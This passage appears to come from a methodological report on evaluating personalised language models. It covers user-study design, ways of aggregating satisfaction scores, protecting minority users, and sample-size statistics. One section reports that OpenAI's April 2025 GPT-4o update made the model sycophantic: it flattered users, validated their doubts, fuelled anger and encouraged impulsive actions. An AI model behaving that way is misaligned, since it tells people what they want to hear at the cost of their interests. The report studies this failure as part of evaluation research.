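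Outside judges can also miss an improvement if they don't know what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues compared responses a model wrote when given the user's complaint with responses it wrote from scratch. A reward model rated the first kind higher in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it was not. The person who complained already has this information, which is a good reason to let them judge the revision.

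### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a company can test a model on real users and still misjudge it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users.

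By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. It does not separate the effect of this feedback from that of the other changes, and it published no figures from the A/B test. It also says that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Evaluators of personalised systems should therefore test for sycophancy with the user's information included, not only on a blank account.

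A larger A/B test would have measured the same short-term approval more precisely. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural concerns even when A/B results are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

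### Asking again after days or weeks

Evaluators can test whether approval lasts by showing people the same responses a week or two later, in a new order and without their earlier choices. If support for the more flattering answer falls, the first judgement was partly a passing reaction. If it stays the same, people may still be wrong about what helped them, because someone who acted on bad advice might never find out it was bad. Evaluators should therefore also ask people what they did with the answer and what happened, and have an expert check factual advice separately.

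Measuring effects over several weeks requires a different design from PRISM-X. If someone talks to four models in an hour, nobody can tell which one affected a decision two weeks later. Researchers have to randomly assign each participant a single system to use for the whole period. They need more participants for this, because they can't compare two systems within the same person. They also have to count dropouts, since the people who liked a system least may be the first to leave.

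Companies often treat continued use as a long-term outcome. Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day share of Love reactions was ten points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active one to two weeks later. People who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to react and to return. The ten-point difference is also about 350 times larger than the best improvement in the A/B test, so the association is weak evidence of what that improvement achieved. People can also return to a system because it flatters them, so continued use does not show that they benefited.

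### A session plan

The plan below is for a study in which researchers learn participants' preferences, test an adapted model on the same day and contact participants again two weeks later. Its numbers are starting points for a pilot. If the method needs lengthy training, the test will require a separate session.

1. Ask for informed consent. Explain that the study will adapt a model to each person's answers, but don't reveal which responses come from that model. Ask separately for permission to contact participants again, to link their data to earlier studies and to publish their answers.

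2. Plan how to handle the data before collecting any. Store names and contact details apart from the answers, and delete the link after the follow-up. Ask participants not to name other people, and check their text before releasing it. If someone withdraws, delete their user embedding or written profile as well as their answers, and explain in advance that removing their influence from a pooled model may be impractical.

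3. Pay for the expected time, including reading, and never make payment depend on which response someone prefers. Fifteen questions for adaptation, 20 for the test and five repeats take about 50 minutes if each needs a minute and the introduction needs ten. At PRISM-X's rate of £12 an hour, that costs £10 per person. Pay separately for the follow-up.

4. Hide which model wrote each response. PRISM-X assigned new labels such as "Model A" in every trial, so participants could not carry an opinion from one trial to the next. Show all responses at the same moment, because a difference in speed could also give a model away. Decide beforehand how to treat responses that fail to load.

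5. Randomise the order of the test prompts and the position of each response, and record both. Ask for a choice first and then a rating of each response. Include options for having no preference and for finding every response unacceptable.

6. Repeat five of the test questions later in the session with the responses in the opposite order. Use ordinary questions of varying difficulty and leave out greetings. The repeats will later help to separate stable preferences from chance.

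7. Add an optional field for a one-sentence reason to about a third of the questions. Show it only after the choice, so that having to explain doesn't influence the decision. Read the reasons from the pilot to find out whether participants understand words such as "helpful" in the same way.

8. After two weeks, show ten of the same response pairs again without the earlier answers. Ask whether participants used any of the advice and how it turned out. Report how many people did not return and how their original judgements differed from those of the people who did, then tell participants which responses came from the model adapted to them.

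## Turning individual judgements into a score for the population

Such a study gives the evaluator a number for each participant's satisfaction with each system, such as the average of that person's ratings. If everyone likes the same system best, the decision is easy. More often, some people are better off with one system and others with another, so the evaluator needs a formula that combines each system's numbers into a single population score. Different formulas can rank different systems first on the same data.

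### Four scores, two winners

Let u_i(s) be person i's satisfaction with system s, and w_i the person's weight in the population, with weights that add up to one. The main candidates are:

- Mean satisfaction: Σ_i w_i · u_i(s)
- Share better off: the total weight of the people with u_i(s) > u_i(generic)
- Worst-group satisfaction: the lowest of the group means. Lowest-decile satisfaction, a variant that needs no groups, is the mean among the least satisfied 10% of people.
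- Geometric mean, or Nash welfare: Π_i u_i(s)^(w_i), which equals exp(Σ_i w_i · ln u_i(s))

Suppose groups A, B and C contain 60%, 30% and 10% of users, and two personalised systems, P and K, are candidates to replace the generic model. For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same ratings, from 0 to 100.

| | A (60%) | B (30%) | C (10%) | Mean | Better off | Worst group | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
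| Generic | 70 | 50 | 40 | 61.0 | – | 40 | 59.8 |
| P | 72 | 62 | 25 | **64.3** | **90%** | 25 | 61.9 |
| K | 68 | 58 | 50 | 63.2 | 40% | **50** | **62.9** |

P ranks first on two scores, and K ranks first on two. Group B scores 12 points higher with P than with the generic model, and group C scores 15 points lower. The mean rises because B has three times as many members as C. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, and C's loss of 38% is larger than B's gain of 24%. Lowest-decile satisfaction agrees with the worst-group score here because C is the least satisfied tenth of users under every system.

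The share of people better off ignores how much each person gains or loses, so group A's two-point gain from P or two-point loss from K determines 60% of this score. If changes of less than three points count as no change, P leaves 30% better off and 10% worse off, while K leaves 40% better off and nobody worse off. An evaluator who reports this share should set such a margin in advance and also report the share worse off.

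The mean and the geometric mean belong to a family called generalised means:

M_p = (Σ_i w_i · u_i^p)^(1/p)

The score is the ordinary mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off person as p falls towards minus infinity. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) favours Nash welfare as a balance between total benefit and fairness. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) supports keeping p at or below 1 on the principle that a score should improve when satisfaction moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, although such a transfer makes no difference at exactly p = 1. In the example, P wins when p is above about 0.4, and K wins when it is below. Reporting this switching point shows readers how much extra concern for badly served users would change the decision.

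### What each score assumes about comparing people

| Score | What must mean the same for everyone |
|---|---|
| Mean | A gain of one point |
| Share better off | Nothing, since only each person's own order of the systems counts |
| Worst group or lowest decile | A level of satisfaction, such as 50 |
| Geometric mean | The zero of the scale |

These assumptions affect the result. Suppose the people in group C are cautious with the scale and would have given 80, 50 and 100 if they had used it as others do. Doubling their ratings changes the means of P and K to 66.8 and 68.2, so K now has the highest mean. K still has the highest geometric mean, because doubling C's ratings multiplies all three geometric means by the same factor.

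Suppose instead that C's members rate everything 20 points too harshly. Adding those points back raises every mean by two points, so P still wins on the mean. But the geometric means become 65.7 for P and 65.0 for K, so the winner on that score changes to P.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) states the general result that, among a standard family of scores equivalent to the generalised means, only Nash welfare is unaffected when individuals use different units, and only the mean is unaffected when they use different zero points. A variant of Nash welfare called the Nash bargaining solution is unaffected by either difference, because it multiplies together each person's gain over a personal baseline. If the baseline is the generic model, however, it can only rank systems that benefit everyone. It therefore can't rank P, which harms group C, or K, which slightly harms group A.

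Another practical weakness of the geometric mean is that a single rating of zero brings a system's score down to zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Evaluators have to choose a scale whose lowest value is above zero, and that value influences the result. They should also calculate the score from individual ratings rather than group means. If half of group C rated P at 10 and half at 40, the group's mean would still be 25, but its geometric mean would be 20.

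A classic defence of the mean is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, the theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose between uncertain prospects in line with expected utility theory. If society also treats everyone symmetrically, and is indifferent whenever all individuals are, it must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem is a good reason to add up utilities, but it doesn't establish whether one person's score of 70 represents the same utility as another's.

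People may also care about how satisfaction is distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a review of how alignment methods combine conflicting preferences, compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The means are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the response that serves everyone equally.

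### Why choices, ratings and bids lack a common scale

Pooled choices show how many people prefer one response, but not by how much. Suppose 80% of people slightly prefer A, with a utility gap of 0.5, and 20% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4.6. B is better on average by about 0.5. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger group picks A 62% of the time and the smaller group 1%, so A wins half of all comparisons, the same result as if everybody were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises with every formula for choice probabilities that isn't linear in the utility gap.

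More answers from each person make it easier to recover the mix of preferences in a population. According to the studies Halpern and colleagues review, two comparisons per person can be enough if certain structural conditions hold. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

But a gap estimated from someone's choices is relative to how randomly that person chooses. In the Boltzmann formula, a careful person with a gap of 1 and a temperature γ of 0.2 picks A 99% of the time, exactly as often as a careless person with a gap of 5 and γ = 1. A score based on their choices would treat them as equally affected.

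Ratings record the size of a difference, but two people may not use the numbers the same way. One participant may reserve 100 for an answer that could not be better, while another gives it to any answer without a mistake. Some people avoid both ends of the scale. People's expectations also differ, since someone who has used a leading chatbot every day may be harder to impress than a beginner.

A common remedy is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes real differences in how much they are affected. In the example, standardising makes group A's two-point preferences about as large as group C's differences of 10 points or more. The standardised means are 0.93 for P, −0.38 for the generic model and −0.54 for K, so K falls from second place to last.

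A better check is to have everyone rate the same few responses, ranging from useless to excellent. If someone gives a useless answer 40 and an excellent one 70, the evaluator can stretch that person's scale to match the others. This assumes people agree about how good those responses are, so the set should contain clear failures and successes, not responses whose quality is a matter of taste. The evaluator can then report the population scores with and without the correction.

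Bids are hard to add up across people with different incomes, because a person's highest bid is roughly the system's benefit to them divided by the value they get from one more dollar. Suppose 10 wealthy users would each pay $4 for system X, and 20 poorer users would each pay $1 for system Y. Total bids favour X by $40 to $20. But if a dollar is worth five times as much to the poorer users, the benefits are 40 units for X and 100 for Y. Bids are therefore more useful for finding out which system each person values most than for adding up benefits across people. Weighting bids by income can correct the total, but the evaluator must assume how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

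### What averaging rankings loses

An evaluator might avoid all these difficulties by asking users to rank the responses and averaging each response's position. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. They show that standard reward learning ranks responses by this score if the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any value. Tuning a model on pooled preferences therefore already applies a voting rule, even if its developers didn't choose one.

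In the example, P has an average position of 1.2, the generic model 2.3 and K 2.5. K comes last, although it beats the generic model on the mean, the worst-group score and the geometric mean. Averaging positions counts group A's drop from 70 to 68 as one position, the same as group C's rise from 40 to 50.

Halpern and colleagues measure this kind of loss by distortion, which compares the best possible mean utility with the mean utility of the policy a method learns from people's choices. For standard reward learning, worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to how sharply those choices follow people's utilities. When people always choose the response they like better, slight and strong preferences look the same in the data.

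Average ranks also depend on which systems the evaluator includes. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y and 40% prefer Y to X, so X leads. The developer of Y then enters a second version that everyone finds slightly worse than Y. The 40% who prefer Y now rank X third, so X's average rank is 1.8 and Y's is 1.6. Y now leads, although nobody has changed their preference between X and Y. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-copies as a flaw in reward learning, where a model often produces many versions of the same answer. An evaluator can reduce it by admitting only one version of each method to the final comparison.

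Majority comparisons avoid this flaw, but they can produce a cycle with no winner, even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one third of people rank three systems X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so no system beats both of the others.

These are examples of a general limit. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two options without regard to a third, and not letting one person dictate the result. Blackorby and Bossert, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Political Economy*, argue that the most promising way around this limit is to use more information than rankings, including comparisons of well-being between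 people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, warns that even when levels and differences of well-being can be compared between people, the feasible rules must leave out a range of questions about distribution.

According to *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), the claim that social choice requires comparisons between people is false on a narrow reading but compatible with current theory on a broader one. The share of people who are better off illustrates why. Its formula never compares two people's satisfaction, but it gives each person one equal vote, so group C's loss of 15 points counts no more than a two-point gain for the same number of people in group A.

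Votes do have one practical advantage over ratings, which is that participants can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option. With ratings, someone who mildly prefers P and knows that the answers will influence a release can rate P 100 and K 0. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that people gain nothing by misreporting under a class of rules that use only the direction of each person's preference on each question. Exaggeration is less of a concern in a paid study whose participants have no stake in the release.

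### Weighting the sample

When a study recruits extra members of small groups, the overall score has to correct for this. If group g makes up a share W_g of the target population and has n_g participants in the study, each of them gets the weight w_i = W_g / n_g.

Suppose a study recruits 100 people from each group in the example. The unweighted means are 53.3 for the generic model, 53.0 for P and 58.7 for K, so P seems slightly worse than no personalisation. If each person is weighted by 0.006, 0.003 or 0.001, depending on their group, the means return to 61.0, 64.3 and 63.2. Wu and Bodhwani note that such a weighted sum requires groups that don't overlap and together cover the whole population. An evaluator interested in both age and religion therefore has to define combined groups or use a statistical model.

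Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use such a model. In their study, HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the US and the UK talked with two anonymous models at a time, from a set of 28, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The statistical model gives each language model i a general skill θ_i and an adjustment for every age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. It then averages these adjustments with population shares w:

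θ_i(population) = θ_i + (1/√3) · (Σ w_age · u_i,age + Σ w_eth · u_i,eth + Σ w_pol · u_i,pol)

Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A score from a mostly young sample could therefore rank the models incorrectly for the whole population.

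The formula adds the three adjustments, so it would miss a preference found only among, say, older members of one ethnic group. Weighting also cannot correct for differences between people who join paid online studies and others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have an interest in the claim that such samples represent the public.

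A developer who wants to know how an update will affect customers should weight judgements to match its own users rather than the census. Weighting by conversations instead of people gives heavy users more influence. Because these scores measure different things, anyone reporting the result should state which weighting they used.

### Minority users and side effects: the framework by Dong and colleagues

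Evaluators also need to know whether personalisation fails some users despite a good average score, and whether it damages anything that satisfaction doesn't measure. Dong and colleagues built a framework to check for both and used it to compare eight methods. It first measures how often users in the data disagree, how consistent each person is, and whether any users are in a minority, meaning that the majority's choice matches theirs less than half the time. Personalisation can raise accuracy from that of a pooled model up to the level of the users' self-consistency.

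The framework measures each method's average accuracy, its accuracy for each user, and its performance for new users who supply 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs. It also measures the "personalisation tax", a loss of general abilities such as reasoning and safety.

Dong and colleagues tested personalised methods on three datasets: P-SOUPS, whose synthetic users have opposed preferences; PersonalLLM, whose users are also simulated; and Reddit summaries judged by five real annotators. The best method was a reward-model version of Li and colleagues' user embeddings. With the most training data, it reached 86% accuracy on P-SOUPS, compared with 49% for the pooled model. The figures were 88% and 74% on PersonalLLM, and 68% and 64% for the real annotators. The annotators disagreed on about half of the pairs, while P-SOUPS users disagreed on all of them. The annotators' data had no repeated judgements,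 so Dong and colleagues could not measure how consistent each annotator was, and it is unclear how much more any method could have gained.

The PersonalLLM results show that an average can hide differences between users. User 8 is the minority user, whose choices match the majority vote only 33% of the time. The averages below are calculated from the published accuracies for the eight users.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Least accurate user | User 8 |
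|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 72% | 35% | 35% |
| Group preference optimisation | 72% | 46% | 81% |
| User embeddings | 84% | 57% | 57% |
| Separate model for each user | 81% | 71% | 71% |

User embeddings do better on average, but separate models do better for the user whose choices are predicted least accurately. This is the same conflict as between P and K. User embeddings learn partly from other users, which seems to help people with common tastes more than user 8. Group preference optimisation, which learns to predict a person's choices from a few examples, has the same average as the pooled model but works well for different people. It was also the best method for new users, with 83% accuracy after 30 pairs, compared with 74% for the pooled model.

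User 8 is simulated, so the result shows that methods can fail a user with unusual preferences, but not how many real people they fail in this way.

To test for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that picked the safer response in 92% of test cases and trained it further on each dataset. After training on P-SOUPS, separate models for each user scored 82% on average. The pooled model fell further, to 70%, as did a model that received only the user's identifier. Training separate models on the Reddit data hardly changed safety. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline in the separate P-SOUPS models to personalisation, but the cause may instead be further training on strongly conflicting preferences. The test covered only the reward models, not the responses of a chatbot tuned with them.

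Safety should be kept out of the satisfaction score. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may be delighted to get them, and their high rating should not offset the safety failure.

### Reporting the distribution

The evaluator should publish the distribution of satisfaction alongside any single score. For each system, the evaluator should chart each person's change in satisfaction relative to the generic model and report the change at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the shares of people better and worse off by more than the chosen margin, and the mean for every group, all with their uncertainty. Group means are not enough on their own, because people with unusual preferences may be scattered across all the groups.

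Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated such a distribution for 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. They estimated each annotator's preferences by fitting weights on 15 features of a response to that person's choices. From these weights, they calculated how well different ways of building one shared model would serve each annotator, with zero meaning no better than picking between two responses at random. Some annotators scored below zero under standard RLHF, and even under the model with the highest possible mean score.

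They then added welfare floors, which require every person's welfare to stay above a minimum. Mathematically, this is the same as maximising the mean with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Higher floors lowered the mean further, and a small number of annotators accounted for most of this drop. These results are estimates from fitted choices and have the scale problem described earlier, and no annotator used the resulting models. Random choice is also a low baseline, and for personalised alignment a floor relative to the generic model is more useful, because users could keep that model.

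A developer can use the distribution to find a better option than any of the systems tested. In the example, giving P to groups A and B and K to group C raises the mean to 66.8 and leaves every group better off than with the generic model. The means of 64.3 and 63.2 alone would not reveal this option, which works only if the developer can tell from a few choices who belongs to group C.

### Choosing one score for a release decision

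Developers still need a rule for deciding which system to release. They can't ship both P and K to everyone, and a team with four scores and no rule can pick whichever score favours the system it already prefers. Developers who compare dozens of versions also need a number they can use without a debate each time. If there is no formula, whoever makes the decision still has to weigh the groups' interests against each other, but does so informally.

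The weighted mean of ratings is a reasonable default because it uses the size of each change and is easy to explain. It should be combined with a limit on how much any group can lose and a separate safety requirement. For example, a developer might release the system with the highest mean among those that pass the safety tests and leave no group more than five points below the generic model. P fails because group C loses 15 points. Group A loses two points under K, so K qualifies if it passes the safety tests. Choosing K over P lowers mean satisfaction by 1.1 points but protects group C.

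The evaluator should write down the rule, the groups and the weights before seeing any results, and afterwards report whether another reasonable score would have changed the decision. The five-point limit is a value judgement that cannot be derived from data. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors give power to whoever sets them, but point out that ordinary RLHF already distributes influence through the choice of annotators. If the floor is written down, people in group C can at least see how large a loss the developer will accept on their behalf and object before the release.

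## Telling differences between people from noise, and how many people that takes

A limit on how much any group may lose works only if the evaluator can tell real losses from chance ones. Suppose everyone in a study gains exactly two points from a new system. Each participant rates both systems on 20 questions, and chance variation in a single rating has a standard deviation of 22 points, roughly the unexplained variation in PRISM-X. Each person's measured change then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A chart of individual changes would wrongly show 39% of people worse off, and a tenth losing about seven points or more.

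### Asking the same question twice

Asking people the same question again shows how much of the disagreement in a dataset is stable. If a person picks the long answer with probability p each time, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 52% (0.36 + 0.16) in the undecided population, where everyone has p = 0.6, and 100% in the divided population, where everyone's taste is fixed. The table adds the mixed population from the earlier example, in which 60 people pick the long answer 80% of the time and 40 pick it 30% of the time.

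| Population | Same person, asked twice | Two different people | Best match, one policy | Best match, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 52% | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 64% | 52% | 60% | 76% |
| Divided | 100% | 52% | 60% | 100% |

Agreement between different people depends only on the pooled share, so it is the same in all three rows. The difference between the first two columns of figures is exactly twice the variance of p across people. So if people agree with themselves no more often than with other people, they have no stable differences for a system to learn.

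Self-agreement also limits what personalisation can achieve. Let a be the average rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers. Then

a ≤ best personalised match ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because a system could give each person what they chose last time, which would match their next choice with probability a. The upper limit is reached when everyone is equally decisive. If a is 70% and the best single policy matches 60% of choices, perfect personalisation would add between 10 and 22 percentage points. If a is 52%, the upper limit is also 60%, so personalisation can add nothing.

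These limits assume that the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, so repeats within a session tend to overstate stability. Repeats after two weeks mostly avoid this problem but also capture real changes of mind. If the repeats reverse the order of the responses, average agreement below 50% suggests that people are choosing by position, because random error alone cannot bring it that low.

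PRISM-X has no test of this kind. Kirk and colleagues use the 68.8% agreement between participants' highest-rated and first-ranked models as a measure of self-consistency, but both judgements come from the same trial. Memory of the conversation raises this agreement, while the change from ranking to rating lowers it. The figure is a reasonable benchmark for how well anyone could predict a participant's ranking, but using it in the formula above would be a mistake.

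### Splitting the variance of ratings

For ratings, the evaluator can separate several sources of variation. Let y be person i's rating of response j on occasion k:

y_ijk = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij + e_ijk

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is how generously person i rates, b_j is how good response j is for people in general, c_ij is person i's particular liking for it, and e_ijk is noise. Generosity cancels out of the difference between one person's ratings of two systems. Pooled tuning can make use of b_j, but only personalisation can make use of c_ij.

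If each person rates each response once, c and e always occur together, and the analysis can only produce person, item and residual variance. A second rating separates taste from noise. The evaluator calculates how strongly three kinds of rating pair vary together:

| Pair of ratings | Covariance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different responses | Person variance | 140 |
| Different people, same response | Item variance | 60 |
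| Same person, same response, twice | Person + item + taste variance | 300 |

In the example, the taste variance is 300 − 140 − 60 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10 points. If tastes follow a bell curve and two responses are equally good on average, giving each person the one they like better raises satisfaction by 0.56 × 10, or 5.6 points. With four such responses, the gain is 10.3 points. If one of two responses is 10 points better for the average person, the gain from personalisation falls to 2 points, because most people prefer that response anyway.

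A real system has to estimate each person's taste. If its estimates correlate at 0.5 with the truth, it achieves half the gain it would get from knowing those tastes exactly, when the responses are equally good on average. A small gain can therefore mean either that people hardly differ or that the method learned little about them.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues estimate a person variance of 144 and a residual variance of 476, so two ratings by the same participant have a correlation of 0.23 (144 / 620). This correlation reflects some people giving higher ratings overall, and doesn't measure whether they consistently prefer one model. The residual combines taste with noise and differences between conversations, which makes the personalised model's 1.46-point lead over pooled tuning hard to interpret. If a fifth of the residual variance were taste, perfect personalisation could gain about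 5.5 points in the simple two-response case, and the lead would be about a quarter of that. If only 2% were taste, the maximum gain would be 1.7 points, and the lead would be close to it.

### Many answers from few people

Stable differences between people also affect how much a sample can prove. If a participant liked the personalised system on the first ten questions, the eleventh answer is partly predictable and adds little information. The design effect measures the loss:

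design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of answers per person, and r is the correlation between two answers by the same person to different questions. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

For choices between two systems, r is the variance of people's individual win rates divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall win rate. If the mixed population's 80% and 30% were win rates for a personalised system, r would be 0.06 / 0.24, or 0.25. At that value, one person's answers can never give more information than 1/r = 4 independent answers, however many questions they answer.

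### FSPO and PReF recalculated

The two small trials with real users had 50 people answering 11 questions (FSPO) and 28 people answering 15 (PReF). Their effective sample sizes depend on r:

| Within-person correlation r | FSPO, 550 answers | PReF, 420 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 420 |
| 0.06 | 344 | 228 |
| 0.17 | 204 | 124 |
| 0.25 | 157 | 93 |
| 1 | 50 | 28 |

Kirk and colleagues estimated how consistently a participant chose the prompted model, getting 0.06 for opening choices and 0.17 for final rankings. These estimates come from a different comparison, so they only suggest a plausible range.

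Singh and colleagues tested FSPO's result with a one-sided binomial test, which treats every answer as independent, and they mention no adjustment for clustering. Their p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ is hard to reconcile with 550 answers. A win rate of 68.2% in 550 independent answers would give a far smaller p-value, and the reported one fits about 246 answers. Perhaps the 550 answers were split between the two comparison models, but Singh and colleagues do not say how many went to each. They also do not explain the "± 1.93" and "± 1.34" beside the win rates. If these were standard errors calculated from independent answers, ± 1.34 would require about 1,100 answers.

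The evidence still supports the conclusion that people preferred FSPO to the base model. With 157 independent answers, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 61% to 75%, compared with 64% to 72% with 550. Even if each person gave the same answer every time, a 68% to 32% split among 50 people would give a p-value below 0.01. Clustering by question could widen the interval further if participants shared the same 11 questions.

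Shenfeld and colleagues report an interval of 57.4% to 76.6% around PReF's 67% win rate but don't state how they calculated it. They can't have treated the answers as independent, because 420 independent answers would give a narrower interval of roughly 62.5% to 71.5%. The reported interval is as wide as about 92 independent answers would give, which implies an r of about 0.25. This estimate is approximate because of ties, and r would fall to about 0.22 if calculated for the 25 participants in the published breakdown instead of 28.

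An r of 0.25 implies that volunteers' underlying win rates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, which fits the wide differences between volunteers in the published breakdown. An evaluator should therefore expect an interval this wide when a method works much better for some people than for others.

### The sample a small gain requires

Whether a study is large enough depends mostly on the size of the difference it has to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that a real difference of the expected size will produce a statistically significant result in 80% of studies. For a choice between two systems, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the required number of independent choices is approximately

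n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true win rate. A win rate of 60% requires about 200 choices, and 55% requires about 780.

In PRISM-X, participants picked the personalised model in 31.8% of opening choices and the pooled model in 28.5%, so the personalised model won 52.7% of the choices that went to either one. Detecting a lead of that size takes about 2,600 independent choices. Participants choose one of these two models in only 60% of trials in a four-model design, so the study needs about 4,300 trials. With four trials per person, that is nearly 1,100 people, twice as many as took part.

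The experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting a difference this small, so its borderline p-value of 0.045 is unsurprising. Studies with so little power also tend to overestimate the difference when they reach significance. If the true win rate were 51.4%, about half the observed lead, the number of choices needed would rise to 10,000.

Ratings are a little more efficient here. Given the residual variance in PRISM-X, detecting the 1.46-point lead would take about 3,500 trials in which a participant rates both models.

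Kirk and colleagues clustered the standard errors for the opening choices by participant, each of whom completed four trials. The standard error of the contrast between the two tuned models was 0.056, and ignoring the clustering gives almost the same value. Few participants therefore seem to have consistently favoured one tuned model over the other across trials.

The rating analysis gives each participant a separate baseline, which accounts for some people rating more generously than others but not for a lasting preference for one model. If the rating gap between models had a correlation of 0.1 across a participant's trials, its standard error would rise by 14%, enough to push the p-value for the 1.46-point lead just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The opening choices suggest that the true correlation is smaller, but an analysis that let the gap vary from person to person would settle the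 question.

Small trials may leave out the pooled model partly because of the sample size it requires. Detecting a 68% win rate over a generic model takes only about 60 independent choices, while the comparison with the pooled model, which isolates the effect of personalisation, may take thousands.

### More people or more questions

The next table shows how many people a two-system study needs to reach the equivalent of 2,600 independent choices.

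| Answers per person | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 624 | 728 | 1,040 |
| 20 | 254 | 377 | 748 |
| 50 | 180 | 307 | 689 |
| Unlimited | 130 | 260 | 650 |

At any of these correlations, a study needs far fewer participants if each person gives five answers instead of one. Increasing from 20 answers to 50 reduces the number needed very little when r is 0.25, and participants may answer less carefully as they tire.

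Each new participant has to read the instructions and supply answers for adaptation before the test begins. If this takes C minutes and each test question takes c minutes, the number of test questions per person that makes the best use of participants' time is √((C / c) × (1 − r) / r). In the session plan described earlier, C is 25 minutes and c is one minute, so the formula gives about 22 questions when r is 0.05, 15 when it is 0.1 and 9 when it is 0.25. A pilot can give a rough estimate of r, and the evaluator should then plan for a somewhat higher value.

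Adding people does not help with every kind of uncertainty. If all participants answer the same m questions, the variance of the average difference between two systems is

(person variance) / n + (question variance) / m + (residual variance) / (nm)

where n is the number of people and the first two terms describe how much the difference varies between people and between questions. With 11 shared questions, the middle term stays the same whether 50 or 5,000 people take part. The study would then give a precise answer about those 11 questions and a vague one about everyday use. Drawing different questions for each person from a large pool largely removes this problem.

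Small subgroups also need more people rather than more questions per person. Suppose people's true changes in satisfaction have a standard deviation of 10 points, and asking each person 20 questions adds the 7 points of noise from the opening example. With 15 people, the uncertainty in the subgroup's average change is about ±6 points, which is too wide to enforce a five-point limit on losses. With 100 people, it falls to about ±2.4 points. Asking the same 15 people more questions would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 15 people took part.

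### Individual winners

An evaluator who wants to go further and name the better system for each person needs more than a handful of answers from each. If two systems are equally good for everyone and each person compares them five times, 37.5% of people will still choose one of them at least four times by chance. In a study of 100 people, about 38 would therefore appear to have a favourite.

Fifteen answers per person are better, but chance still affects the results a lot. If every PReF volunteer had a true win rate of 67%, about 8% would prefer the adapted response at least 13 times out of 15, and another 8% would prefer it seven times or fewer. Establishing that one person prefers a system 60% of the time takes about 200 answers from that person, or more than three hours at a minute each.

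A better estimate for an individual combines their answers with the group average. The person's own win rate gets a weight of mr / (1 + (m − 1)r), and the group average gets the rest. Suppose a system wins 60% of comparisons overall and all five of one person's. With r = 0.05, the person's own result gets a weight of 21%, and the estimate is 68%. With r = 0.25, the weight is 63% and the estimate is 85%.

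Individual estimates of this kind vary less than the true values, so they would understate how many people a system makes worse off, whereas raw averages overstate it. The evaluator should instead fit a model that directly estimates the spread of true changes, and use the fitted distribution to report the shares of people better and worse off.

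## Using simulated users beside real ones

Confirming that personalisation has a small advantage over pooled tuning can take thousands of human choices. A persona simulator can make that many in a few hours, but its choices are only useful if they resemble those real people would make. Several studies have compared simulated and human choices directly.

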